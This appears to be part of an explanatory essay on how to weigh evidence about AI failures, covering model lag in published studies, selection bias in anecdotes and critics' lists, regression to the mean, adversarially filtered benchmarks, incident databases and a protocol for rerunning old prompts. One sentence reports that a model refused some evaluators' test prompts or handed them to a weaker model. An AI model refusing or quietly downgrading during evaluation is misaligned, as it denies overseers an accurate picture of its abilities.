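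Those eighteen months are not comparable with the nine months of progress in *Frontier Lag*, because the medical figure includes the time a paper spent in review, while the ECI gap is supposed to stop at the test date. A model's age is also a poor guide to its strength, since a cheap model released last week counts as current while a strong model that nobody has beaten for a year counts as old.

Some of the increase in average model age would have happened even if researchers had chosen models sensibly, because a model that gets no new releases ages by one quarter every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimated that if researchers had kept testing the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average age would have risen by 0.753 quarters per quarter. It actually rose by 0.329, so moving to newer models offset about 56% of the ageing (1 − 0.329/0.753). This fits *Frontier Lag*, which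 describes researchers switching to better models, but more slowly than developers release them.

Randomised controlled trials, which assign participants to groups by chance, are the studies doctors generally trust most. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the models in these trials were 4.62 quarters, or about 14 months, older than those in other empirical studies. They argue that the gap comes from the choice of model rather than the time a trial takes. Of the trials that named a model that could be dated, 62% used a family with no new release since 2023, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families that were still getting releases, trials were no further behind than other designs.

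The finding about age seems sound, but the explanation is weaker. It rests on 22 trials, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues acknowledge that this is too few to rule out an effect of trial length. Their measure also hides such an effect because, for a model family still under development, they count from the newest release before publication, regardless of which version the trial used. A slow trial of an early GPT-4 therefore looks as current as a quick test of the latest version. A slow trial also gives the developer more time to abandon the model before the results come out.

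The medical audit puts "ChatGPT" in the same family as GPT-3.5. Only half of the trials that named a model gave a version or other detail that could identify it, compared with 83% of the studies that tested models against each other. Some trials in the 62% may therefore have used a newer model.

### Forty papers in detail

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined only 40 papers and reports that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, but published the details of every one. Iacono chose them to cover many kinds of task and publication, so they can't show how common a problem is in research as a whole. One person did all the coding, and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro helped find papers and check dates.

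The newest model in each paper was a median of 281 days old when the paper appeared, with a range of 11 to 939 days. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. In 35 of the 40 papers, at least one tested model family already had a successor. Only seven papers gave enough detail to identify the exact build tested.

Even preprints and quickly published journal articles can rely on old models. The newest model in each of three preprints that appeared on the same day in July 2026 was between 455 and 722 days old. One dental study came out three days after acceptance, and its newest model was already about 287 days old.

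Individual papers also show how long publication can take after a model is tested. Researchers studying how GPT-4o describes science queried the model in October 2024, and their paper appeared in February 2026, more than 15 months later. They revised the text in the meantime but did not run the model again.

That was typical, as only three of the 40 studies clearly reran some or all of their tests on a successor model. One of them, on treatment guidelines for prolonged seizures, began with the free ChatGPT-3.5 and later added GPT-4o and GPT-5, which was three weeks old when the study was published. In another paper, on students' opinions of a chatbot built on GPT-4o, the researchers used GPT-5 to polish their English but didn't test it as the chatbot. Iacono doesn't treat this lag as a fault in itself, because findings about people's trust or habits may last longer than a model's score.

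### Why studies fall behind

The most obvious cause is the time it takes to run, write up and review a study. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) points out that findings can be partly out of date when they appear. But if the test dates in *Frontier Lag* are right, the gap it measures already existed on the day of the test, before any review began. Review time then explains why papers are even further behind when people read them. It can explain the measured gap only where the assumed test date is too late.

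Cost is another likely cause of the lag. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026), a benchmark for sorting texts into categories, deliberately covers models that cost at most 15 cents per million input tokens. Its author reasons that researchers with tens of thousands of texts won't pay for the strongest models. Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to use GPT-5.4 mini to read the papers in their own audit, but switched to DeepSeek V4 Flash partly because it cost about 7% as much per token.

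Access can also limit what researchers test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside safety testers often share a single connection to a new model and quickly reach its usage limits. These testers were examining models before release, so their experience is only indirect evidence about academics who use public products. Academics may more often be limited by grants that don't cover the fees.

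Some researchers also have good reasons to avoid frontier models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) advises social scientists to start with small, open models so that others can repeat their work. A developer can change or withdraw a commercial model without notice, after which a study that used it can't be repeated exactly. A study that follows this advice may be excellent social science but provide little evidence about the best AI of its day.

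Nobody has worked out how much each cause contributes to the lag. Gringras and Salahshoor warn against treating the difference between two rows of their delay table as the effect of peer review, since the rows use different date assumptions and partly different papers. They also have no data on study authors' budgets or access.

### An outdated model doesn't make a finding wrong

A study can trail the frontier and still be right. In *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT* (July 2026), Prasad called a comparison of medical AI tools in *Nature Medicine* "already obsolete" because its latest tests were four months old at publication. The ranking may have changed in those four months, but the date alone can't show that it did.

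None of the three audits shows whether the published results still hold. Gringras and Salahshoor stress this limit, since they did not rerun any studies. Finding out requires new tests, such as those in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, where Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 newer models. Of these findings, 44% had largely disappeared, 34% had weakened, 16% still held and 6% had become stronger.

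## How failures are collected and how the selection biases them

People can cite a failure only if someone noticed it, recorded it and passed it on, which people seldom do for successes. The woman with the wedding guest list posted her screenshot because the chatbot's count was wrong. If it had correctly answered 19, nobody else would have heard about it. Most failures that readers see come from viral anecdotes, lists that critics built by hand, tests whose makers kept only questions that certain models got wrong, or incident databases. These sources select failures in different ways, so each needs a different correction.

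### Viral anecdotes

An anecdote starts to circulate when a user sees an error and thinks it worth posting. The post normally contains one question and one answer, without saying how often the user asked or whether the chatbot had answered similar questions well. Users also pick errors that surprise them, so anecdotes over-represent mistakes on questions that people find easy, such as the car wash question that Karpathy mentioned. A slightly wrong pension calculation may do more harm, but the user may never notice it, and is less likely to post it because it isn't amusing.

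Even very rare errors can produce a steady flow of public screenshots. Suppose chatbots handle a billion requests a day and make a ridiculous mistake on one in every 100,000. If one in a thousand of those 10,000 daily mistakes leads to a post, the public sees ten new screenshots every day. If developers then cut the error rate to a tenth while use grows tenfold, the number of screenshots stays the same. Readers should therefore expect a steady flow of embarrassing answers whether or not the models are improving.

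The selection also weakens each individual screenshot as evidence. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a chatbot's success rate on some question is 50% or 90%. How far a failure helps depends on how it came to the reader's attention:

| What the reader learns | Chance of this at a 50% success rate | Chance of this at a 90% success rate | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only try failed | 50% | 10% | 50%, by 5 to 1 |
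| At least one of 20 tries failed | 99.9999% | 87.8% | 50%, by 1.14 to 1 |
| Exactly one of 20 tries failed | 0.002% | 27.0% | 90%, by about 14,000 to 1 |

A screenshot of one wrong answer looks the same in all three cases. If the user asked once and would have posted the answer whether it was right or wrong, the screenshot is decent evidence for the lower success rate. If she kept asking until the model gave a wrong answer, it is almost no evidence. If the other 19 answers were right, the complete record is strong evidence for the higher success rate.

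For n tries, the ratio in the middle row is (1 − 0.5ⁿ)/(1 − 0.9ⁿ), which approaches 1 as n grows. At 100 tries it is 1.00003. The relevant n also includes tries by everyone else who might have posted. Once a trick question has spread online, thousands of people have probably tried it, and the answers they share are the failures.

If the number of tries is unknown, the screenshot shows only that the error can happen. That is still useful, because a strange error can suggest a weakness that nobody had thought to test. Measuring the weakness requires choosing the questions before seeing the answers. Someone who announces that she will ask the same question 20 times and then reports all 20 results provides better evidence than a hundred people who each post only their funniest result.

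### Hand-built lists

Lists that critics build by hand are more useful to a reader because they usually contain the exact prompts and answers. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who works on common sense in machines, published one such list in August 2020. Their *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* contains 157 tests of GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which the first ChatGPT descended. Most of the prompts were openings of short stories about everyday life, which GPT-3 had to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a cold absent-mindedly pours bleach into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it.

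Marcus and Davis wrote the prompts to be hard for the technology of the time. They then tried the prompts on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every one that the game continued reasonably. They kept no record of what they dropped. Of the remaining 157 tests, they judged 71 to be successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed.

The 45% failure rate may overstate how often GPT-3 failed at common sense, because the number of tests that the AI Dungeon step removed is unknown. If it removed 50 that GPT-3 would also have passed, the failure rate for all the tests the two experts wrote would be 34%. If it removed 1,000, the rate would be 6%. Even the corrected rate would apply only to prompts designed to be difficult.

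Marcus and Davis themselves call the totals "essentially meaningless", say that the tests are not a representative sample of anything, and discourage other researchers from using them as a benchmark. They published every test so that readers could see what their magazine article criticising GPT-3 was based on. They deserve credit for explaining how they chose the tests, which few people who publish failures do. Nobody could correct for the AI Dungeon step if Marcus and Davis had not disclosed it.

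Marcus and Davis's disclosure also shows that the 157 tests are not independent. They used only about 83 prompts, because all but nine prompts ran at two settings, and some of the prompts are near-duplicates. In one story, someone adds grape juice to cranberry juice, and GPT-3 had the drinker die or fall ill. Marcus and Davis noticed that they had left out a word, so they corrected the prompt and reran it. Both versions ran at both settings, so this one mistake about grape juice accounts for four of the 70 failures.

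The temperature setting seems to have mattered a great deal. A temperature of 0 removes randomness from the model's answers, and the other setting kept it. In the first 45 tests on the list, GPT-3 succeeded in 14 of 23 at temperature 0 and in only 2 of 22 at the other setting. In the bleach story, for example, the drinker ended up in hospital at temperature 0, while at the other setting he took a second gulp and found it tasted fine. Quoting only the random continuations would have made the same model look much worse.

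Some of the grades are also debatable. In another story, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup with his eyeglasses. GPT-3 had him ask a neighbour to share a spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because people in restaurants don't do that. But the story already had him doing something people in restaurants don't do. Someone looking for failures is unlikely to be the most generous grader, and a more generous one could have counted several of the failures as passes.

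Davis compiled another list, *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, in June 2022, around the time he and Marcus reran the old one on a newer GPT-3. He describes the results as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure, but not very drastically", and says they represent the majority of his experiments. He also mentions leaving out about ten runs of one story that GPT-3 got right. If a list showed one wrong answer to such a story and omitted ten right ones, readers would think the model always failed on it, when it failed about one time in eleven.

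The same list shows how a critic who finds one weakness can collect many failures from it. Davis told GPT-3 that a woman's cow had died the day before and asked when it would be alive again. The model's answers included nine months. He varied the names and wording and got several more absurd answers, including one that relied on Judgment Day. When he asked instead whether the cow would ever be alive again, GPT-3 correctly said no. The wrong answers seem to come from a single weakness, a tendency to accept the false assumption in the word "when". Counting them as separate failures would exaggerate how much the model got wrong.

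When ChatGPT appeared, other people started their own lists of failures. In *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures*, first released in February 2023, a month before GPT-4, the computer scientist Ali Borji sorted ChatGPT's errors into eleven categories, such as reasoning, arithmetic, coding and bias. The archive is a good record of what went wrong with that early system, but sorting errors by type doesn't show how common each type was. A category with many examples may just be one that people enjoyed testing.

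A reader can allow for this kind of selection by looking for any statement about what the author left out, counting distinct problems rather than runs, and checking whether the failures cluster at one setting. Testers can use the resulting list of suspected weaknesses to decide where to look in a newer model, but they shouldn't use the list's share of failures in any estimate.

### Regression to the mean

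GPT-3 succeeded in 71 of the 157 tests, even though AI Dungeon had handled the kept prompts badly. One reason is that the game and the plain model were slightly different systems. But even the same system would probably have passed some of the tests on a second try. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases picked for an extreme result to look more ordinary when measured again.

A model with a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly will fail about 50 of them on the first try. If a tester saves those 50 and asks them again, the model will pass about 25, even though its success rate on each question is still 50%. A tester who had discarded the other 50 questions might conclude that the model had fixed half of its errors. If she had repeated those questions too, the model would have failed about 25 of them, and its total score would still be about 50%.

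The effect is smaller if the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose the model has a 90% success rate on 50 of the questions and 10% on the other 50. It again fails about 50 on the first try, of which about five are easy and 45 are hard. On a second try at these 50, it passes about 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, for a total of 4.5 + 4.5 = 9 passes, or 18%.

| The 100 questions | Failures on the first try | Passes when the tester repeats those failures |
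|---|---|---|
| All have a 50% success rate | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| 50 have a 90% rate and 50 have a 10% rate | 5 + 45 | 9 (18%) |
| The model always passes 50 and always fails 50 | 50 | 0 (0%) |

The general rule follows from the same steps. If a question has success rate p, the chance that the model fails it and then passes it is (1 − p)p. Adding this up over all questions and dividing by the expected number of failures gives the share of failures that an unchanged model should pass on the second try. With m for the average success rate and V for the variance of the success rates across questions, this share is

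m − V/(1 − m).

In the mixed example, m is 0.5 and V is 0.16, so the result is 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18. When the questions differ more in difficulty, V is larger and fewer failures disappear by luck.

A reader needs repeated testing to tell which row applies, because the model scores 50% in all three on a single round. If the tester in the mixed example keeps only the questions that the model fails three times in a row, about 36 hard questions and almost no easy ones (about 0.05) remain. The model passes about 10% of these on the next try, which is its true rate on the hard questions. A list of failures confirmed by repeated testing is therefore much better evidence than a list of single failures.

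### Adversarially collected tests

Some test makers apply the same kind of selection on purpose, a method called adversarial collection. They show each candidate question to one or more named models and keep it only if enough of them get it wrong. They do this because the best models have come to score above 90% on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, and a test that every model nearly aces can't measure further progress. But the filter also ensures that the chosen models will score badly.

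#### How questions get in

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 academic questions written by experts, has one of the strictest filters. Contributors first submitted each question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and submitted text questions to o1-mini and o1-preview as well (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). A question with an exact answer advanced only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could advance if one model answered correctly, since that might have been a lucky guess. The questions that passed went through two rounds of human review. A $500,000 prize pool gave contributors a reason to keep looking for questions the models would miss.

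SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, has a much looser filter. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), question writers looked at answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question if at least one answer was wrong, even if the other three were right.

The difference between these rules is easy to underestimate. Assume for simplicity that every model has the same success rate on a question and that their answers are independent. The chance that the question passes each filter is then:

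| Success rate of each model | SimpleQA: at least one of four wrong | Humanity's Last Exam: all six wrong (text, exact answer) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.99% | 53% |
| 50% | 94% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 34% | 0.0001% |

SimpleQA's rule removes some of the easy questions but keeps many. The rule for Humanity's Last Exam removes nearly every question that the models could answer even half the time. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so this rule's true effect is less extreme than the table suggests, but it still skews the set toward questions the models fail.

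#### Why the first scores are low

On the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues had used all four models to filter the questions, and they acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". They attribute the nonzero scores to chance variation between tries (regression to the mean) and to guessing on the multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the exam.

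The record of attempts to stump these models is less well known than the best filter model's score of 8%, but it gives a better idea of what they could do. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 succeeded. Experts trying to write a question beyond the models' reach therefore failed roughly four times out of five, which the 8% score doesn't reflect. Individual models didn't necessarily answer 80% of the questions, because a correct answer from any one model was enough to reject an exact-answer question, and contributors may have counted several edits of one question as separate attempts.

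Bowman concludes in *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks* that an absolute score on such a test is meaningless as a measure of ability, because anyone who makes errors, human or model, would score zero on a test made only of the questions they missed. If a history professor answers 1,000 questions about her period and misses 40, she scores 0% on a test made of those 40, though she answered 96% of the original questions correctly. The 0% would be an absurd measure of her knowledge of history, and a filter model's score is no better as a measure of its knowledge of a subject.

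The revision of SimpleQA is a rare case in which we can see a filter lower a score. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the test from 4,326 questions to 1,000 to remove duplicates and doubtful answers. After they had cleaned up the answers, 1,073 questions remained, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.4. (The score combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it tries to answer.) They thought this left too little room for improvement, so they removed 73 questions that all three of their filter models had answered correctly, and the score fell to 55.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not changed, and losing 73 questions that it would mostly have got right is enough to explain the drop.

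#### Why the ranking can mislead

A filter would matter less for comparisons if it lowered every model's score equally. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested whether filters do this. They filtered each of four existing language tests with 18 different models, producing a separate version for each model. Their method trains many small classifiers on a model's internal representation of the questions, removes the questions that these classifiers mostly get right, and repeats until few such questions remain. They then ran all 18 models on each filtered version.

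Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filter. Apart from the very weakest, which had no room to drop, models typically fell several places when the filter used the same underlying model as they did, and none rose.

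These models were small by today's standards, and automatic filtering isn't the same as people writing questions to beat a chatbot. Phang and colleagues had only two tests written by people in this way, and found signs of the same unfairness but not enough evidence for a firm conclusion. Bowman also co-authored the paper, so his argument and its results don't independently support each other.

The scores at the launch of Humanity's Last Exam don't settle the matter either. Grok 2, which wasn't used in the filtering, scored only 3.0%, so the exam was clearly hard for other models too. But o3-mini, which also wasn't used, scored 13.4% on the text questions, against 7.8% for o1, which was. o3-mini may have been better at such questions, or the filter may have removed many that o1 could answer and left those that only o3-mini could.

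Wei and colleagues used Anthropic's models as a check on SimpleQA for the same reason. They conclude that the test is probably hard for frontier models generally, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 28.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 38.2%. That seems right, but the scores also reflect how often each model declined to answer, which was 35% of the time for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o. On the questions they attempted, Claude was right 44.5% of the time and GPT-4o 38.0%. Claude may just have skipped the ones it was unsure of, or the filter may have put OpenAI's models at a modest disadvantage.

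#### Bad questions survive the filter

A filter that keeps only the questions a model gets wrong will keep almost every question with a wrong answer in the key, because the model's correct answer is marked wrong. Suppose 3% of the candidate questions have a faulty key and the model answers 80% of the sound ones correctly. Out of 100 candidates, the filter keeps the three faulty questions and about 19 sound ones, so more than 13% of the finished test is faulty. If the model answers 95% of the sound questions correctly, the faulty share rises to 38%. The better the filtering model, the larger the share of its recorded failures that are actually the test makers' errors.

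Phang and colleagues found a pattern of this kind, in which stronger filters left more questions that human labellers had disagreed on, although disagreement can also mean that a question is ambiguous or just difficult. Results from SimpleQA suggest the same pattern. Wei and colleagues estimated from a random sample of 1,000 questions that about 3% were flawed. Haas and colleagues, who had already favoured harder questions when removing duplicates, discarded 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) because their sources were conflicting or ambiguous. They applied a stricter standard, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a higher rate of bad questions among the hard ones would help explain the difference.

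Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the official answers to 15.4% of the public questions in Humanity's Last Exam. A model that answered every undisputed question correctly and matched none of the disputed answers would therefore score about 85%, and its remaining "failures" would be weak evidence about what it knows.

#### What later scores can show

Bowman's argument is decisive against taking a filter model's score at face value. It has less force against comparing scores over time, since later models face the same fixed questions and had no part in choosing them. On Humanity's Last Exam the change has been dramatic:

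| Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | Full exam, at launch |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% | Highest score at the time |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | 2,158 text questions, one answer each, with Claude Opus 4.8 as fallback |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | With tools |

The launch score is from Phan and colleagues, and the later ones are from Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* and Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*. The conditions differ too much to calculate a growth rate from the table, and part of the jump between August and November may be due to the tools. But regression to the mean can explain at most a small part of the overall rise, because the filter models scored only between 2.7% and 8.0% when Phan and colleagues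 ran them again.

The exam also shows how quickly a low first score goes out of date. *Nature* published it as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) at the end of January, a year after its launch. Two weeks later, the best score was about six times o1's. The launch scores showed how a set of 2024 models did on questions that people had picked because those models got them wrong, so even at the time they did not measure how much AI knew about academic subjects.

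The meaning of a low score on a hard new test therefore depends on how its makers chose the questions. If the model being tested helped to filter them, its score is very weak evidence of its ability. If a different model did, the score is better evidence, but it still measures performance on unusually hard questions rather than on the subject as a whole. Bowman recommends a slower method, in which test makers decide what the task involves and pay careful workers to write a representative sample of it. A score on such a test can at least support a claim about how often a model succeeds.

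### Incident records

Incident databases collect failures that had consequences outside testing. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, builds its entries mainly from news reports that people submit. An entry describes what happened and when, and names the alleged developer, the organisation that used the system and those it harmed. It rarely identifies the exact model, because reporters rarely find that out. Reliance on news also biases the selection, since a bizarre mistake by a famous company's chatbot is much more likely to be included than a mundane one by an unknown supplier's.

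The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a more specialised database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. It lists each decision's court, date, the party who used AI, the type of invented material and the penalty. The column for the AI tool often contains only a product name such as "ChatGPT", or a note that the use of AI is implied. Courts want to know whether a lawyer checked the citations, and they have little reason to ask which model snapshot or reasoning mode was used.

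Dates can sometimes show which model was responsible. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case of this kind, a New York court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 over a brief with citations that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers had filed the brief on 1 March, two weeks before GPT-4 came out, so the citations must have come from an older model. ChatGPT's paying customers could use GPT-4 by June, so someone who went by the date of the decision could easily have blamed GPT-4 instead.

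The larger problem is that these databases count failures but not uses. The number of recorded cases is the product of several quantities, most of them unknown. Suppose lawyers use AI to help with 10 million filings, and 1% of the drafts, or 100,000, contain an invented citation. If the lawyers miss the problem in 5% of those drafts, the courts notice a fifth of the ones missed, and half of the resulting decisions reach the database, the database will contain 500 cases. With everything else the same, it would also contain 500 cases if there were 50 million filings and an error rate of 0.2%, even though the AI would be making this error a fifth as often.

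A growing count of court cases involving citations invented by AI doesn't show that models are getting worse. If the number of filings written with AI help quadruples while the error rate per filing halves, the number of cases doubles. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented citations, which raises the count without any change in the models. If lawyers became more careful, the count would fall even if models invented as many citations as before.

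An incident involves a failure by a person as well as a machine. An invented citation reaches a judge only if the lawyer didn't look it up. So a database like Charlotin's is good evidence that people rely on AI without checking it and that this has harmed their clients, which is what a bar association needs to know. It is weak evidence about how often any particular model invents a case, and weaker still about the best model now available. To estimate how often a model invents cases, someone would have to take a random sample of drafts, note which model and configuration produced each one, and check every citation.

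### Selected successes

Demonstrations have the opposite selection bias. Companies launching a model show what it did well, and enthusiastic users post the program that worked rather than the failed attempts. This selection makes a success weaker evidence of capability, just as selecting for failures weakens anecdotes about what a model can't do. One success on a single planned try favours a 50% success rate over a 10% rate by 5 to 1. At least one success in 20 tries favours it by only about 1.14 to 1, because even the weaker model has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

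Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with a list of selected successes. In tests before the release, the new models came up with three working electronic devices, answered two open questions about black holes and, in 30 hours, formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem so that a computer can check it. These results are remarkable, and they are no less real for having been selected, but a physicist can't tell from a list of successes how likely the model is to solve her own problem.

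Some demonstrations include the number of tries. Journal du Net reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used two open-source models to predict the structure of the protein shells of viruses used in gene therapy, and succeeded in 28 of 34 cases. That is a success rate of about 82% for that task in that setup. But Anthropic chose which projects to announce, and it would have had less reason to announce one that succeeded in 8 of 34 cases.

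## Repeating an old failure on a current model

The most direct way to check whether an old failure persists is to ask a current model the same question. This often takes only minutes, but a careless rerun can mislead as badly as the original screenshot. Someone who pastes the wedding guest list into GPT-6.2 Astra once and gets 19 has shown that Astra can count that list, but not how often it does so or whether it can count other lists. The old chatbot might also have answered 19 on a second try.

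### A protocol for reruns

1. Keep the original wording, including any files and earlier messages. If the tester tidies up the question, a better answer could come from the new wording rather than the new model.
2. Add fresh variants, such as guest lists with other names and numbers. A model may have learned the answer to a famous question without getting better at the task. If the question has only two possible answers, some variants should change a fact so that the other answer becomes right. Otherwise a model that always gives the same answer will look as if it understands.
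3. Include questions that the old model got right. A test made only of old failures can't find any losses, and regression to the mean will make even an unchanged model look better on it.
4. Ask each question many times, in a new conversation each time. A single answer can be a fluke in either direction, and a model that can see its earlier answer may simply repeat it.
5. Choose the configuration in advance and write it down with the date and snapshot. To learn what current AI can do, use the strongest tier with reasoning and tools. A second run in the old configuration helps to separate the effect of the model from that of the setup.
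6. Grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Decide first what counts as right, then shuffle the old and new answers together. A grader who expects progress may read the new model's doubtful answers generously, and a sceptic may do the opposite.
7. Run the old model again too, if it still exists. This control run shows how many of its failures would have disappeared by luck, and whether the new test is easier than the original one.

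The fifth step includes checking which model answered. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

Few people will do all of this to check a screenshot of a failure. Someone with ten minutes should at least ask the original question several times and try a few variants of it.

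### How many tries are enough

If a model has a success rate of p, the chance that it fails n independent tries in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that n straight failures leave reasonably possible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failures in a row | Success rate could still be as high as (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

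From about 30 tries on, 3 divided by the number of tries gives nearly the same figure.

Ten failures in a row are therefore weak evidence that a model can't answer a question. The same bounds apply to failure rates after a run of successes. A model that counts the guest list correctly ten times out of ten could still miscount it a quarter of the time.

These bounds cover only the question the tester repeated. A hundred tries on one guest list can't show how the model does on other lists. A tester who can run only 100 tries and wants to know how well the model counts guests in general would learn more from 20 lists with five tries each.

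### Counting changes in both directions

Suppose a tester gives the same 80 questions to an old model and a new one, asks each question several times and records the most common answer.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 28 | 8 | 36 |
| Old model wrong | 12 | 32 | 44 |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 80 |

The new model gets 40 questions right and the old one gets 36. The difference of 4 is the 12 questions that only the new model gets right minus the 8 that only the old model gets right. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subtraction to compare two prompts, because a new prompt can raise the total while lowering performance on some questions.

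Only the 20 questions whose results changed help show which model is better. If the models are equally good, each of those results was as likely to change in one direction as the other, like a coin toss. Twenty tosses split at least as unevenly as 12 to 8 about half the time, so 12 gains and 8 losses are poor evidence of progress. With 12 gains and only 2 losses, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be about 1.3%. This is McNemar's test, which assumes that the questions are distinct, so ten rewordings of one puzzle shouldn't count as ten questions.

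A tester who repeated only the 44 old failures would have found 12 of them fixed and might have reported that the new model solved 27% of the old one's problems. She would have missed all eight losses, which were among the 36 questions she left out.

### Marcus's prompts on a newer GPT-3

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander reran six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. They came from an article criticising the model that Marcus and Davis had published two years earlier. *My Bet* (2022) reports that a newer version of GPT-3 got four right. One prompt described a dining table too wide for a doorway. The old model's answer was to cut the door in half with a table saw, while the new model's was to take the legs off the table. Alexander gave half a point for a story about a lawyer who wears a bathing suit to court and nothing for a muddled conversation about a present, for a total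 of 4.5 out of 6. He also reran nine prompts that GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, had failed. The newer GPT-3 got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he graded.

Alexander kept the original wording. He also tried a similar example for each GPT-2 prompt, in case OpenAI had fixed Marcus's examples by hand. One GPT-2 prompt was "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", which the model completed with "Spanish". Marcus had counted the same answer from GPT-2 as wrong, since most people in Trenton, New Jersey, speak English. Alexander argued that Spanish was a sensible guess because Americans rarely tell each other that they are fluent in English. When he asked directly what a person from Trenton most likely speaks as a first language, the model answered English. The direct question showed knowledge that the original prompt had not, but it was a different question, so a tester should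 report the two results separately.

The score of 4.5 is hard to interpret without a control run. If the original GPT-3 had a 50% chance of getting each of the six prompts right, it would have got at least four right on a second try 34% of the time. If its chance was 20%, it would have done so less than 2% of the time.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, ran 80 examples from their 2020 list on the newer model at its default settings. Successes rose only from 45% to 50%, and failures fell from 45% to 40%. Some earlier successes also disappeared. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly answered that if two of six frogs leave a log and three more join, there are seven, but in 2022 it answered five.

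Davis and Marcus objected that by testing only old failures, Alexander "could only detect improvement, not deterioration". Developers release a model if it is better on average by the measures they care about, and Davis and Marcus pointed out that nobody checks whether every old skill survives. They were right, so we can't tell from Alexander's score how much GPT-3 had improved overall. But he had found prompts that the old model failed and the new one passed, and Davis and Marcus got the same result as he did on the dining table prompt, for example. These particular mistakes were therefore not fixed limits of this kind of model.

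The rise from 45% (71 successes in 157 tests) to 50% (40 in 80) is also uncertain. A rough 95% range for the change runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 18, so the results are compatible with no progress or with quite a lot. The true uncertainty is larger, because the 157 tests used many prompts twice.

Davis and Marcus knew which model they were grading and used a strict scale. In one story, a diner had no spoon for his soup, and GPT-3 advised him to ask the waiter for a spoon, or failing that a fork or a straw. They marked this as a failure because of the fork. They observed that the new model's errors were subtler and much less bizarre, but their totals can't reflect that improvement. Alexander also graded his own test knowing which model he was grading, in a post defending a bet that AI would soon stop making such mistakes.

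Their runs also show the risk of relying on a single answer. On the prompt about grape juice in cranberry juice, Alexander got a clearly correct continuation. Davis and Marcus got one that said the mixture wouldn't taste great, and they marked it as flawed.

### GPT-4 and the dispute over contamination

In 2023 a reader of Alexander's post gave all 15 of its prompts to GPT-4, which answered every one correctly. This test had some of the same gaps as Alexander's. All the prompts were old failures, so a perfect score couldn't reveal a loss like the one on the frog question. The reader had also told GPT-4 to complete the prompts in 50 words or less, so the configuration had changed along with the model.

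The argument that followed was mostly about contamination, the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data. One commenter suspected that OpenAI had deliberately trained GPT-4 on Marcus's well-known examples. Another doubted this, and added that articles about GPT-3's failures mostly reprint its wrong answers, so training on them wouldn't obviously teach a model the right ones. But critics often explain the right answer too, which weakens this argument. Marcus, for instance, had pointed out that the dining table would fit through the door if turned on its side.

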